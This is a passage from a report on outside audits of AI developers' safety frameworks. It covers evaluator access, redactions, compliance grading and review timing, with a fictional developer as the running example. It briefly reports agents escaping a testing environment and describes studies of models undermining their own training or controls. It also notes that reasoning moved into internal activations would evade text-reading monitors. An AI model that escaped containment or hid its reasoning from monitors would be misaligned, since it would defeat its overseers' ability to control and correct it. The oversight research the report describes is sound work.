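Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it wants to do the work, but the Hugging Face breach supports its argument. The agents had escaped from a testing environment, and Apollo points out that the problem arose much earlier in development than outsiders usually test a model.

Employee-like access also lets reviewers follow a clue without negotiating for each file. But few organisations will get it, and those that do may want to stay on good terms with the company. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a small group of embedded evaluators with deep access and a larger group of more independent auditors with less access. Developers can use both, and outsiders with no access to lose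 may be more willing to question what the embedded team reports.

### What auditors do when a company refuses evidence

If management restricts a financial auditor's work, International Standard on Auditing 705 requires the auditor to ask management to lift the restriction. If management refuses, the auditor must inform the board, or whoever else oversees management, and look for another way to get the evidence.

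If the auditor cannot get the evidence another way, it considers how much the missing evidence could matter. When the effects could be material but limited to part of the accounts, it gives a qualified opinion, which approves the accounts except for the possible effects of the gap. When the effects could be material and widespread, the auditor withdraws if that is practicable and the law allows it. Otherwise it issues a disclaimer, stating that it cannot give an opinion.

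A reviewer could apply the same reasoning to Larkfield. If the company withheld the test records for three models, the reviewer could report that the other 17 complied and name the three it could not check. If Larkfield withheld the records for all 12 internal models, the reviewer should decline to give a conclusion about the whole company, however good the public models looked.

These rules work better for company accounts than they would for AI safety. A company that must file audited accounts cannot easily ignore a disclaimer, and investors will notice one. A developer that volunteered for a review can cancel it, and the public may never learn that it began. The developer could also look for a more accommodating reviewer. Brundage and colleagues want to prevent this by standardising the terms of engagement. Announcing each review before it starts would also help, because people would notice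 if no report appeared.

### Three sets of terms

Since the summer of 2026, developers have given outside reviewers very different terms. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigated the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI in August. METR began working inside Anthropic in October. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo and three other organisations. Apollo's agreement is described in the most detail. The terms below come from Goyal and colleagues, Reuters, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), with more details from UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

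| | Hugging Face investigation | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Three | Six | Six |
| Duration | Six days on site | Under way since October | Four months |
| Systems | Records of what the agents did | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can use | Agreed models, training checkpoints, code and data |
| Excluded | Queries to the main model; questions beyond the seven agreed | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anything OpenAI withholds for technical, security or intellectual property reasons |
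| Contact with staff | OpenAI assigned a technical contact | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo can suggest others |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact any non-public information | No veto over findings; METR can publicly question redactions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

### The Hugging Face investigation

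Reuters reports that OpenAI planned for the researchers to spend two days on site. The visit grew to six days over three trips, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last trip, after they had pointed out gaps in the data. If they had left after two days, they would have written their report from a less complete record, so the agreed length of a review can limit the evidence as much as a refusal to provide it.

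The researchers praised the access that OpenAI eventually gave them and stood by their findings. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. METR and Redwood also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's feedback, but said they had removed nothing else that was important to their conclusions.

They also admitted that they had worried about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. METR does not accept payment for its evaluations, but it did want future access. The admission is useful because a change of emphasis could affect what readers conclude even if every fact stayed in the report. A ban on company vetoes would not remove this pressure, since the researchers put it on themselves.

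### Negotiations over publication

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said days later that they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October Anthropic had become more open in its talks with some evaluators. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

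Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. It kept the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports, and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

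One proposal in the talks was to have employees watch embedded review teams as they worked. An observer might stop a reviewer from copying a secret, but few engineers would describe a lapse with someone from management in the room. Logging the files that reviewers open would protect much of the same information while leaving engineers freer to speak openly.

Another proposal was to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be reasonable for individuals, because a reviewer can't forget one developer's secrets when visiting its rival. But a ban on whole organisations would have forced METR to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and few other reviewers have the experience to replace it.

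Evaluators set out their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed it by the time of the Reuters report. The evaluators asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also wanted embedded evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

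METR published its own proposals on 14 October. It asked developers to let evaluators be open about redactions and limits on access, and to allow private interviews and timely publication. A report that appears months after a release may be accurate but too late to influence the decision to release.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Reuters reports that Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for evaluators. Evaluators in the first tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public. The third tier has similar publication rights to the second and adds employee-like access. METR is the only organisation in it so far.

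The first tier includes SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, whose current task is to assess what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. A trial period is a sensible way to test whether an evaluator can keep secrets. But if Anthropic can block the first report and then decide whether to promote the evaluator, the evaluator has a reason to avoid writing anything unwelcome. Anthropic could reduce this problem by basing promotion only on competence and security, and by publishing its reasons when it refuses.

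UA.News reports that Anthropic compares METR to the government examiners who work permanently inside large banks. The working arrangements are similar, but a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and the examiners can order it to make changes. METR can only publish what it finds, under an agreement that Anthropic entered voluntarily.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not be financially dependent on the company they assess, and Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic. But Accenture would probably not meet the stricter standard of separation requested in the open letter.

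### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced that Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models and safeguards. Each has a different task, and the agreements give them different amounts of freedom.

Apollo will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own training or the controls on them. It plans one report on whether training rewards this behaviour, and another on whether the behaviour appears in tests or internal use and whether anyone could detect it. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data or request redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain publicly which questions it could not assess and how any redactions affected its conclusions. If the two disagree about whether OpenAI withheld something to protect a secret or to protect its reputation, no outside party will settle the dispute.

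METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, according to the announcement Mowshowitz quotes. It can query checkpoints from the run and read the records of OpenAI's monitors. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of those monitors.

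OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had proposed that independent researchers should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. A narrower review can still find something important in the training run it covers, but it provides little evidence about problems in other runs.

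ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main phase of training. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that Transluce can use only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance.

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. OpenAI may become safer by fixing what Goodfire finds, but the arrangement is mostly expert help rather than an independent check on the company.

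### The dispute over Altman's pledge

On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Many AI safety researchers think the November terms fall well short of this, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must tell OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. That rule would especially discourage employees who want to report a lapse confidentially. Tomek Korbak, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company now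 wanted to abandon quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and can obtain formal statements from the company about things they learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

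OpenAI also presented the programme as support for its commitments under the White House accord. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that the programme meets those commitments, but he argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge, which the announcement did not mention. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI chose credible partners and valuable questions.

The critics are right that OpenAI has not yet kept the pledge. Unlike the assessors, its employees can talk to colleagues without asking the company's permission each time, and can investigate a problem without first agreeing which claims and models it concerns. OpenAI calls this a first phase and could still give assessors more access, but "over time" does not commit it to a date. The access is still much better than the six days OpenAI gave the Hugging Face investigators, particularly because Apollo and METR can run experiments on the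 models.

### Conclusions from redacted evidence

METR's November study of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), states that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions. METR had the right to disclose that this evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

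Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that study. This right appears broader than the "narrowly defined" redactions Reuters described in its account of the general agreement, although the study may have had its own terms. Readers should therefore check what a company removed as well as how it describes its redaction rights.

The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR thought it had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain about it. Most readers could have trusted METR to report a simple fact correctly, such as the date a test finished. But other experts might have reached a different conclusion from the ambiguous evidence, and they could not examine it.

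In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could simply confirm. Cotra argues that nobody can develop good standards if reviewers publish their judgements but not their evidence. Financial auditors can keep a client's bank statements private partly because their profession has agreed on how to check them, but AI reviewers have no such agreement, so the public loses more when their evidence stays hidden.

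Anthropic's concern about helping other developers speed up is also legitimate, especially if faster progress is itself the danger. One compromise would be to give the full report to a second group of outside experts and publish whether they agreed. Brundage and colleagues suggest sharing unredacted reports with boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. This would help those people act on the findings, but other researchers still could not check them.

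By contrast, METR stated in its May report on four developers' internal use of AI that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise. A reviewer can say this in one sentence without revealing secrets. Without such a statement, readers cannot tell whether a redaction hid an employee's name or the main reason for the conclusion.

### Which limits weaken a conclusion

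A limit weakens a conclusion when the missing material could have changed it. Larkfield's reviewer loses nothing important by using a company laptop, reading the security plans under escort or never having a copy of the weights, as long as the schedule allows for the slower work. Readers of the report on the late tests do not need the model's size or the engineers' names. But if Larkfield removed the test dates, readers would have to take the finding on trust, even though the reviewer had seen the evidence.

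Whether a reviewer needs the three kinds of material that Anthropic withholds from METR depends on the question. A reviewer doesn't need customer data to check whether Larkfield's tests finished on time, but does need to read some real conversations, perhaps with identifying details removed, to find out whether people are misusing a chatbot.

Legal privilege usually protects communications between a company and its lawyers, but not the underlying facts. Larkfield could withhold its lawyers' opinion on the late tests and still hand over the tickets and logs. Excluding privileged material would harm the review more if the lawyers had run the whole internal investigation, because the best account of what happened might then be privileged.

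A reviewer may need to know a model's architecture to judge how well it can be monitored. If a new design let a model do more of its reasoning in internal activations and less in text, monitors that read the text would catch less. A reviewer who could not see the design might overestimate those monitors, unless experiments on the model revealed the change.

Restrictions weaken favourable findings more than unfavourable ones. If reliable logs show that Larkfield used a model on 28 February and finished testing it on 6 March, the breach is certain whatever other files the company withheld. A finding of no late tests is much weaker if the company chose which files and staff the reviewer saw, and weaker still if the reviewer is not allowed to say which models were excluded.

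## How a reviewer judges compliance

A reviewer with records, interviews and access to the models still has to decide what counts as keeping a promise, and there are no common rules for deciding this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist. Two careful reviewers could therefore read the same records at Larkfield, the fictional developer with two late tests, and publish different verdicts.

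### From a sentence to a test

Larkfield's sign-off rule might read: "No model enters use until it has passed our dangerous-capability tests and the responsible officer has approved it." This is clearer than many real commitments, but a reviewer still has to decide what its terms mean. A model might "enter use" when the testers first query it, or only when an engineer on another project does. It might have "passed" after the main batch of tests or after the last one. Approval might require the officer to have read the results, or only to have signed.

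Operationalisation means turning a broad commitment into something observable. Larkfield's reviewer could define first use as the first request from anyone outside the testing team, completion as the end of the last planned test run, and approval as a signature dated after the officer received the full results. The reviewer can then find a date for each in the records. Under these definitions, the February and August models fail on approval as well as on testing, because the officer signed before the results were complete.

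*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through successive versions of developers' safety frameworks. It counted a change as material if it altered the commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who must act, how strong the duty is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. A reviewer can use these six features as a checklist for any commitment. Larkfield's rule, for instance, has no disclosure element, so the reviewer could not fault the company under this rule for failing to disclose a late test.

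The reviewer also needs to compare the versions of the framework directly. Zhu examined eight revisions that developers had explained publicly and found that the explanations did not fully identify 64% of the material changes. A reviewer who relied on such explanations could easily apply the wrong wording to an event from early in the year.

A reviewer does best to settle the definitions before opening the records. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration, which means writing down the questions, measures and criteria for success before seeing any results. A reviewer who already knows that Larkfield's last batch finished on 6 March will find it hard to decide impartially whether "passed" includes that batch.

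### Grading the framework's own sentences

Homewood and colleagues describe three methods, the simplest of which is to grade the company against each commitment as written. The grade can be pass or fail, a degree of compliance, or, less commonly, the reviewer's confidence that the company complied.

The choice of scale changes how the result sounds. Larkfield's rule covers every model, and staff followed it for 18 of the 20, so Larkfield fails on a pass/fail scale but would probably be "partially compliant" on a scale with a middle grade. A reviewer using the confidence scale would report almost no confidence that Larkfield complied, because the ticket dates and the engineer's account prove that it did not.

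This method takes the least work, since nobody has to write a more detailed standard first, and readers can compare each grade with the sentence it refers to. But the result depends heavily on how the reviewer interprets vague sentences, and it gives the company little help in fixing problems. Larkfield would not learn from a grade of "partially compliant" that its access system lets people in while the testing ticket is still open.

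Middle grades may also cause disagreement between reviewers. To check the study's coding, Zhu had two further AI models sort a sample of changes into announced, partially announced and silent. They agreed with the study's final codes in 76% of cases, and in 94% when announced and partially announced were merged. This evidence is only suggestive, because no human coded the changes independently of Zhu and judging an announcement differs from judging compliance. Still, a reviewer who wants a "partially compliant" grade should define it in advance, perhaps as a breach in no more than a tenth of cases.

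An overall percentage is even less reliable, because it depends on how finely the reviewer divides the framework. If Larkfield has ten commitments and breaks one, it complies with 90% of them. A reviewer who splits each of the nine it kept into three parts will report 27 out of 28, or 96%, even though Larkfield did nothing differently.

### Objectives and controls

The second method replaces each commitment with an objective, which is a concrete outcome that must hold, and a set of controls meant to produce it. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, the objective is to keep a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough) accurate after a model's release. The controls include naming two staff members to monitor it, reviewing the threats every quarter and holding a meeting after each release. The company, or a firm it hires, writes the controls and puts them into practice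 before the review. The reviewer then tests a random selection and notes any deviations.

For the sign-off rule, the objective could be that nobody uses a model before its tests are complete and the officer has considered the results. The reviewer might find the following:

| Control | Exists? | Well designed? | Worked all year? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write a test plan for each model | Yes | Yes | Yes, 20 of 20 |
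| Testers close the testing ticket before anyone opens access | Yes | Partly; nothing enforces the order | No, 18 of 20 |
| The officer signs before first use | Yes | No; the officer may rely on a team leader's word | Yes, 20 of 20 |
| The access system blocks untested models | No | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Larkfield has not met the objective, and this time it learns why. The most instructive control is the officer's signature. The officer signed for all 20 models, as the control required, but this did not stop two of them from going into use too early.

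The main danger of this method is that the controls may not capture the original commitment. If Larkfield had listed only the test plans and the signatures, it would have passed 40 checks out of 40 in a year when it broke its framework twice. The reviewer should therefore start by asking whether a company could satisfy every control and still break the commitment. Testing only a random selection of controls adds to the danger. If Larkfield lists all three controls and the reviewer tests two at random, the chance of skipping the tickets is one in three.

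Writing controls can be expensive, particularly if the company hires a professional firm. Someone also has to revise them when the framework changes. Anthropic's policy, for example, went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. Rigid controls can also slow a company's response to new risks. If a control requires a particular forty-question biology test, staff may keep running it after a better test appears.

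Homewood and colleagues think staff find controls easier to follow than vague requirements, which may improve compliance. Companies can also borrow from existing standards, since finance and technology firms have used controls for years.

### Whether a control exists, makes sense and worked all year

The last three columns of Larkfield's table cover separate questions that accountants already distinguish in SOC 2 reports. Technology companies commission these reports to show customers how they protect data, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria. In a Type 1 report, the auditor assesses whether the company has described its system fairly and designed suitable controls as of one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also assesses whether the controls worked throughout a period, often three months to a year, and lists the tests performed and any exceptions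 found.

If Larkfield fixed its access system in November, a review modelled on Type 1 and dated 31 December would find a sound control and no sign of the late tests. A review of the whole year modelled on Type 2 would find both lapses, but one that started in September would find neither. All three reports could be accurate, so readers need to check the dates as well as the verdict.

The reviewer may only need to see a control once to establish that it exists. To judge its design, the reviewer assumes that staff follow it exactly and asks whether a dangerous model could still get through. Judging whether it worked requires records from the whole period. Some controls may never have been used. If no Larkfield model failed its tests, for example, the rule for stopping a failed model was never applied, and the reviewer cannot say that it worked. A drill would provide some evidence.

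Evidence about some controls goes out of date faster than evidence about others. Gomez and colleagues expect assurance about release gates and escalation rules to last relatively well because companies seldom change them. They expect assurance about a model's filters to go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. In December, a reviewer can use records to judge whether a company followed its sign-off rule all year, but a test that the filters passed in March is weak evidence that they still work.

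SOC 2 has an advantage over compliance reviews of safety frameworks because an outside body writes the criteria that the company's own controls must meet. In a review of a safety framework, the company may have written both the controls and the criteria. Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that the certifications developers already hold, such as SOC 2, extend to compliance with their safety frameworks.

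### Maturity scales

The third method grades the quality of a process instead of checking whether staff kept a particular promise. It uses a process maturity framework, a scale of how well defined, consistent and measured a process is. The levels below come from the Institute of Internal Auditors, as cited by Homewood and colleagues, with Larkfield's testing as the example.

| Level | General meaning | Testing at Larkfield |
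|---|---|---|
| 1. Reactive | Informal and inconsistent | Staff run tests when someone remembers |
| 2. Repeatable | Documented, and staff can repeat it | Staff usually follow a written procedure |
| 3. Defined and managed | Fully defined, consistent and measured | Staff follow it for every model, and someone counts late tests |
| 4. Sustained | Managers use data to improve it | Managers use the count to remove causes of delay |
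| 5. Optimised | Outsiders confirm that it is among the best | Outsiders verify the results, and staff pilot new methods |

The target is often level 3. Larkfield has a written procedure but did not follow it consistently, and nobody counted late tests, so it is at level 2 and misses the target. A more generous reviewer might consider 18 out of 20 consistent enough for level 3 and overlook the missing count.

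A company's maturity grade can also conflict with its compliance record. At another company, one careful engineer might test all 20 models on time from memory, with no written procedure. That company would be at level 1 even though it kept its promise every time. A third company might measure its delays every month and reduce its late tests from six a year to two. It could reach level 4 while breaking the same rule as often as Larkfield did.

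Homewood and colleagues think maturity scales probably go beyond what a compliance review needs, because the company has to define several levels when only one of them marks compliance. In their example scale for a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities, level 5 requires forecasts as consistently good as those of the best human forecasters, which is far more than such a commitment would normally imply.

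Maturity scales are common in software development, but companies seldom use them to assess compliance, and they are costly to create. They can also give too little credit for simple fixes. An automatic block on untested models would prevent most late tests at Larkfield but might not raise the company's maturity level. A maturity grade is more useful to a board that wants to know whether staff are likely to keep following a rule next year.

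The three methods would give Larkfield these results:

| Method | Verdict on the sign-off rule | What Larkfield learns |
|---|---|---|
| Grading the sentence | Fail, or "partially compliant" | Staff broke the rule for two models |
| Testing controls | Objective not met | Nothing enforces the order of testing and access |
| Grading maturity | Level 2, below the target of 3 | The process needs consistency and measurement |

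When a rule sets clear dates, the reviewer can judge compliance by the rule's wording and use the company's controls to explain the verdict. Readers then learn whether the company kept its promise, and the company learns what to repair.

### Vague commitments in real frameworks

Many real commitments are much harder to judge than Larkfield's. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management, with results from 8% to 34%. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions such as pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it relied on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. These scores apply to the documents, several of which have since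 changed, and a company with a vague framework may still behave carefully.

The word "may" usually permits an action without requiring it. In 2025 Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions on its capability and safeguards assessments. It could consult no experts without breaching that sentence. A reviewer who marks such a sentence "compliant" makes the company's record look better than it is, so it is more accurate to list it separately as creating no obligation.

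A newer example, version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, combines a permission with a duty. As Anthropic describes it, the Long-Term Benefit Trust may request outside reviews of risk reports, and the company must brief the Trust regularly. The Trust can choose never to request a review, but Anthropic would violate the policy if it stopped the briefings. Because the description gives no interval for them, a reviewer would have trouble deciding whether two a year were enough.

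Exceptions can weaken a commitment that seems firm. In OpenAI's framework of April 2025, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) advises the company's leadership, but Stelling and colleagues quote a provision that the leadership "can also make decisions without the SAG's participation". A decision made without the group is therefore not necessarily a breach.

Revisions sometimes remove the detail that made a commitment checkable. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds used to refer to AI research "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". Zhu found that a later version compares the pace only with "historical rates". The 2x figure was only an example, but a reviewer could at least have compared a measured rate with it. Under the new wording, the reviewer must choose both the baseline period and the size of the increase.

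Companies can write commitments that a reviewer can check. Amazon's framework, as Stelling and colleagues quote it, required the team running the most critical capability tests to report any result above the threshold to the head of model development, the chief security officer and the legal counsel. A reviewer could check whether each result above the threshold was reported to all three. The quoted rule has no deadline for reporting, but one would be easy to add.

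### Interpret, ask or leave the question open

If Larkfield had a second commitment, to "consult outside experts where appropriate", and consulted them about 3 of its 20 models, the reviewer would have to decide whether that was enough.

One option is for the reviewer to interpret the phrase. The reviewer might decide that consultation is appropriate whenever a model scores close to a danger threshold. If five models did so, and the three consultations each covered a different one of them, Larkfield missed two. This keeps the judgement independent, but Larkfield could reasonably object that it never made such a specific promise.

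Fixed conventions make interpretation less arbitrary. Zhu treats a present-tense description such as "we test every model" as equal in strength to "must", so a company cannot weaken a promise by describing it as current practice. Zhu also treats items after "including" as part of the commitment, but items after "for example" as illustrations only. Reviewers should state their conventions in the report and note whether another reasonable reading would change the verdict. Often the verdict would be the same, and the dispute over wording can then be dropped.

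Alternatively, the reviewer can ask the company what it meant. The staff who wrote the commitment may have a sensible definition in an internal document. But if Larkfield writes its definition after the events, it can choose one that fits what it did, such as consulting experts only when its own team felt unsure. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) criticises voluntary safety commitments as circular in this way, because companies define safety, judge whether they have met their own standards and interpret the results. A definition written before the events deserves much more weight than one written for the reviewer.

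The reviewer can also report that compliance cannot be determined. Homewood and colleagues allow for this when there is too little information to settle what a requirement means. This finding is honest and avoids accusing a company of breaking a promise it may not have made. However, companies with vague frameworks would then receive fewer adverse findings than companies with precise ones. To counter this, the reviewer can publish how many commitments the company kept, how many it broke and how many could not be judged.

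A sensible reviewer will use a phrase's ordinary meaning if that is clear enough to decide the question, ask for an earlier definition if it is not, and leave the question open if reasonable readings still lead to opposite verdicts. The reviewer can then propose better wording in the report. Homewood and colleagues recommend replacing optional clauses with if-then commitments. Larkfield's clause could read, "If a model scores above 60% on our biology test, an outside biologist will review the results before anyone uses it."

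### How many cases to check

Once the test is clear, the reviewer must decide how many models to apply it to. A random sample of n of Larkfield's 20 models misses both late tests with this probability:

(20−n)(19−n) ÷ 380

The chance of finding both is n(n−1) ÷ 380, which is much lower than the chance of finding at least one.

| Models checked | Finds at least one late test | Finds both |
|---|---|---|
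| 5 | 45% | 5% |
| 10 | 76% | 24% |
| 15 | 95% | 55% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% |

The last column matters because a single late test can look like an accident, while two with the same cause point to a weak control. A reviewer who checks 15 models will almost certainly learn that Larkfield broke its rule, but has only slightly more than an even chance of finding both late tests. If only one model had been tested late, the reviewer would have had a one-in-four chance of missing it.

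Auditors sample because companies often have thousands of transactions. If Larkfield had granted 20,000 access permissions and 10% of them broke a rule, a random sample of 29 would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one violation. At the same 10% rate, the reviewer needs to check 15 of the 20 models for similar confidence. Sampling would therefore avoid only a quarter of the work for the models, compared with nearly all of it for the permissions. At half a day per model, checking the other five adds two and a half days and removes the sampling error. The reviewer should check every item when the group is small and the check is simple.

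The reviewer may still need to use a sample for more expensive work, such as rerunning the tests. Concentrating on the models outsiders see least can make the sample more useful. Five models chosen at random from the 12 internal ones would have had a 68% chance of including at least one late test, compared with 45% for five chosen from all 20. The reviewer would then have to state in the report that the sample provides no evidence about the public models.

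### How serious a lapse must be

One exception breaks a rule that covers every model, but it does not have to change the reviewer's verdict on the whole company. Accountants ask whether a problem is material, meaning that it could reasonably affect the decisions of someone relying on the report. They can usually start from a sum of money, but AI safety has no comparable unit. Brundage and colleagues note that the field has not agreed how much an AI system can change before its certificate needs renewing.

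Under US rules for auditing financial controls, the severity of a weak control depends on what it could reasonably have let through, whether or not anything went wrong. This principle also works well for safety reviews. Larkfield's two models may have been harmless, but the same gap would have let staff use a dangerous model for a week before anyone knew. A harmless outcome is therefore a poor reason to call the lapses minor. It would be more reasonable to call them minor if another safeguard covered the gap, for example if only four researchers could use the models that week, on computers with no internet connection.

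The lapses are more serious because they were repeated. The February test was late, nobody noticed the delay or fixed its cause, and the August test was late too. It would be worse still if a manager had known a test was late and opened access anyway, because the reviewer would then have less reason to trust the company's other statements.

A serious lapse can be harder to prove than a minor one. Of the lapses Anthropic disclosed in 2024, the clearest breach was finishing evaluations three days late. Running evaluations without basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability was probably more serious, because it could have made a dangerous model look safe. A reviewer who relies too much on dates will tend to exaggerate delays and overlook weak tests.

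As with definitions, the reviewer should decide what counts as serious before seeing the evidence. Larkfield's reviewer might treat a delay of less than a day as minor if the model closely resembles one that has already passed. Any longer delay would be serious, as would repeated minor delays with the same cause. Under these rules, both of Larkfield's late tests would count as serious. Larkfield could comment on the rules but should not have the final say.

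### The forms a conclusion can take

A reviewer of a safety framework can use the same four main forms of conclusion as financial auditors, unless a law requires a different scale.

| Conclusion | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Clean | The company complied in all important respects |
| Qualified | It complied except for a serious but confined problem, or a confined gap in the evidence |
| Adverse | Serious failures were so widespread that it did not comply overall |
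| None | The evidence has gaps too large to support any overall verdict |

A reviewer can find lapses and still reach a clean conclusion. In a SOC 2 report, for example, an auditor can list exceptions and give a clean opinion if the company met the criteria despite them. Readers who want to know about individual lapses therefore have to read more than the opinion.

The right conclusion for Larkfield depends on what the review covered. If it covered a framework with twelve commitments and only the sign-off rule failed, a qualified conclusion would be reasonable: "Larkfield complied with its framework, except that staff used two internal models before their tests were complete." If it covered only the sign-off rule, an adverse conclusion would be more accurate, because there would be nothing else to weigh against the failure. A company that wants to avoid an adverse conclusion therefore has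 an incentive to add easy commitments to the scope.

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its scope and exclusions, its level of assurance, its conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning behind them. In one of their sample conclusions, the auditors "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". The words "this deployment" are important because they limit the finding to one release. The same finding about one of Larkfield's 18 compliant models would be true, but readers would learn nothing from it about the other two.

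They also expect that companies may fix problems before an audit's results appear. This is good for safety, but it can make a verdict on past compliance too favourable. If Larkfield installs an automatic block in December, the report can record the repair but should still describe the two lapses, which happened before the block existed.

Vague commitments can also prevent the reviewer from reaching an overall conclusion. If seven of Larkfield's twelve commitments are too vague to judge, an overall finding of compliance based on the other five would mislead most readers. The reviewer should then give a verdict on each of those five and decline to give one on the framework as a whole.

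## When reviews take place

Larkfield's reviewer examined the whole year and found both late tests, but by then the first was ten months old and the company had repeated the mistake. The detection delay, the time between a lapse and its discovery, depends mainly on what prompts a review: the company's own choice, a scheduled date, an event such as a release, or an alert from continuous monitoring software. Homewood and colleagues discuss ad-hoc, time-based and event-based reviews, and Brundage and colleagues add continuous monitoring.

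### When the company chooses

A developer that has never had an outside review may want to arrange one when its staff have time. Arranging reviews this way costs the least, because the company can stop after one. A competent reviewer can find the same problems as at any other time, but the gaps between reviews may be long, and outsiders have no assurance that another will follow.

The company can also choose a review period that makes it look good. Larkfield's managers might notice the February lapse in their own tickets and invite a reviewer in August to examine March to July. Every model that went into use in those five months had passed its tests first, so the reviewer would correctly report full compliance. To prevent this, the reviewer should choose the period, or at least insist that it start where the last review ended.

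A company may also withdraw partway through a review. In its pilot study of four developers' internal use of AI, METR let each participant withdraw without public disclosure at any point before approving the release of its non-public information. This probably made it easier to recruit companies, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew.

### At fixed intervals

With time-based reviews, the company sets the dates in advance. The usual interval in other industries is a year. The table shows how long Larkfield's two lapses, at the end of months 2 and 8, would go unreviewed if a reviewer checked every model's dates on the last day of each interval.

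| Interval | Reviews per year | First lapse waits | Second lapse waits | Average wait for a lapse on a random day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 10 months | 4 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 2 | 4 months | 4 months | 3 months |
| 3 months | 4 | 1 month | 1 month | 1.5 months |

More frequent reviews bring diminishing returns. Moving from yearly to half-yearly reviews cuts the average wait for the next review by three months and adds one review a year. Moving to quarterly reviews cuts the wait by another month and a half but adds two more reviews a year, and moving to monthly reviews cuts it by one further month but adds eight more. Homewood and colleagues warn that very frequent reviews can tire staff, cost more than they are worth and become superficial.

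None of these schedules would have caught a late test in progress, because each lasted only about a week. The main benefit of a review at the end of month 3 or month 6 would have been to prevent the second late test, by exposing the February lapse in time for Larkfield to fix its access system before August. A year-end review would have come too late to do this.

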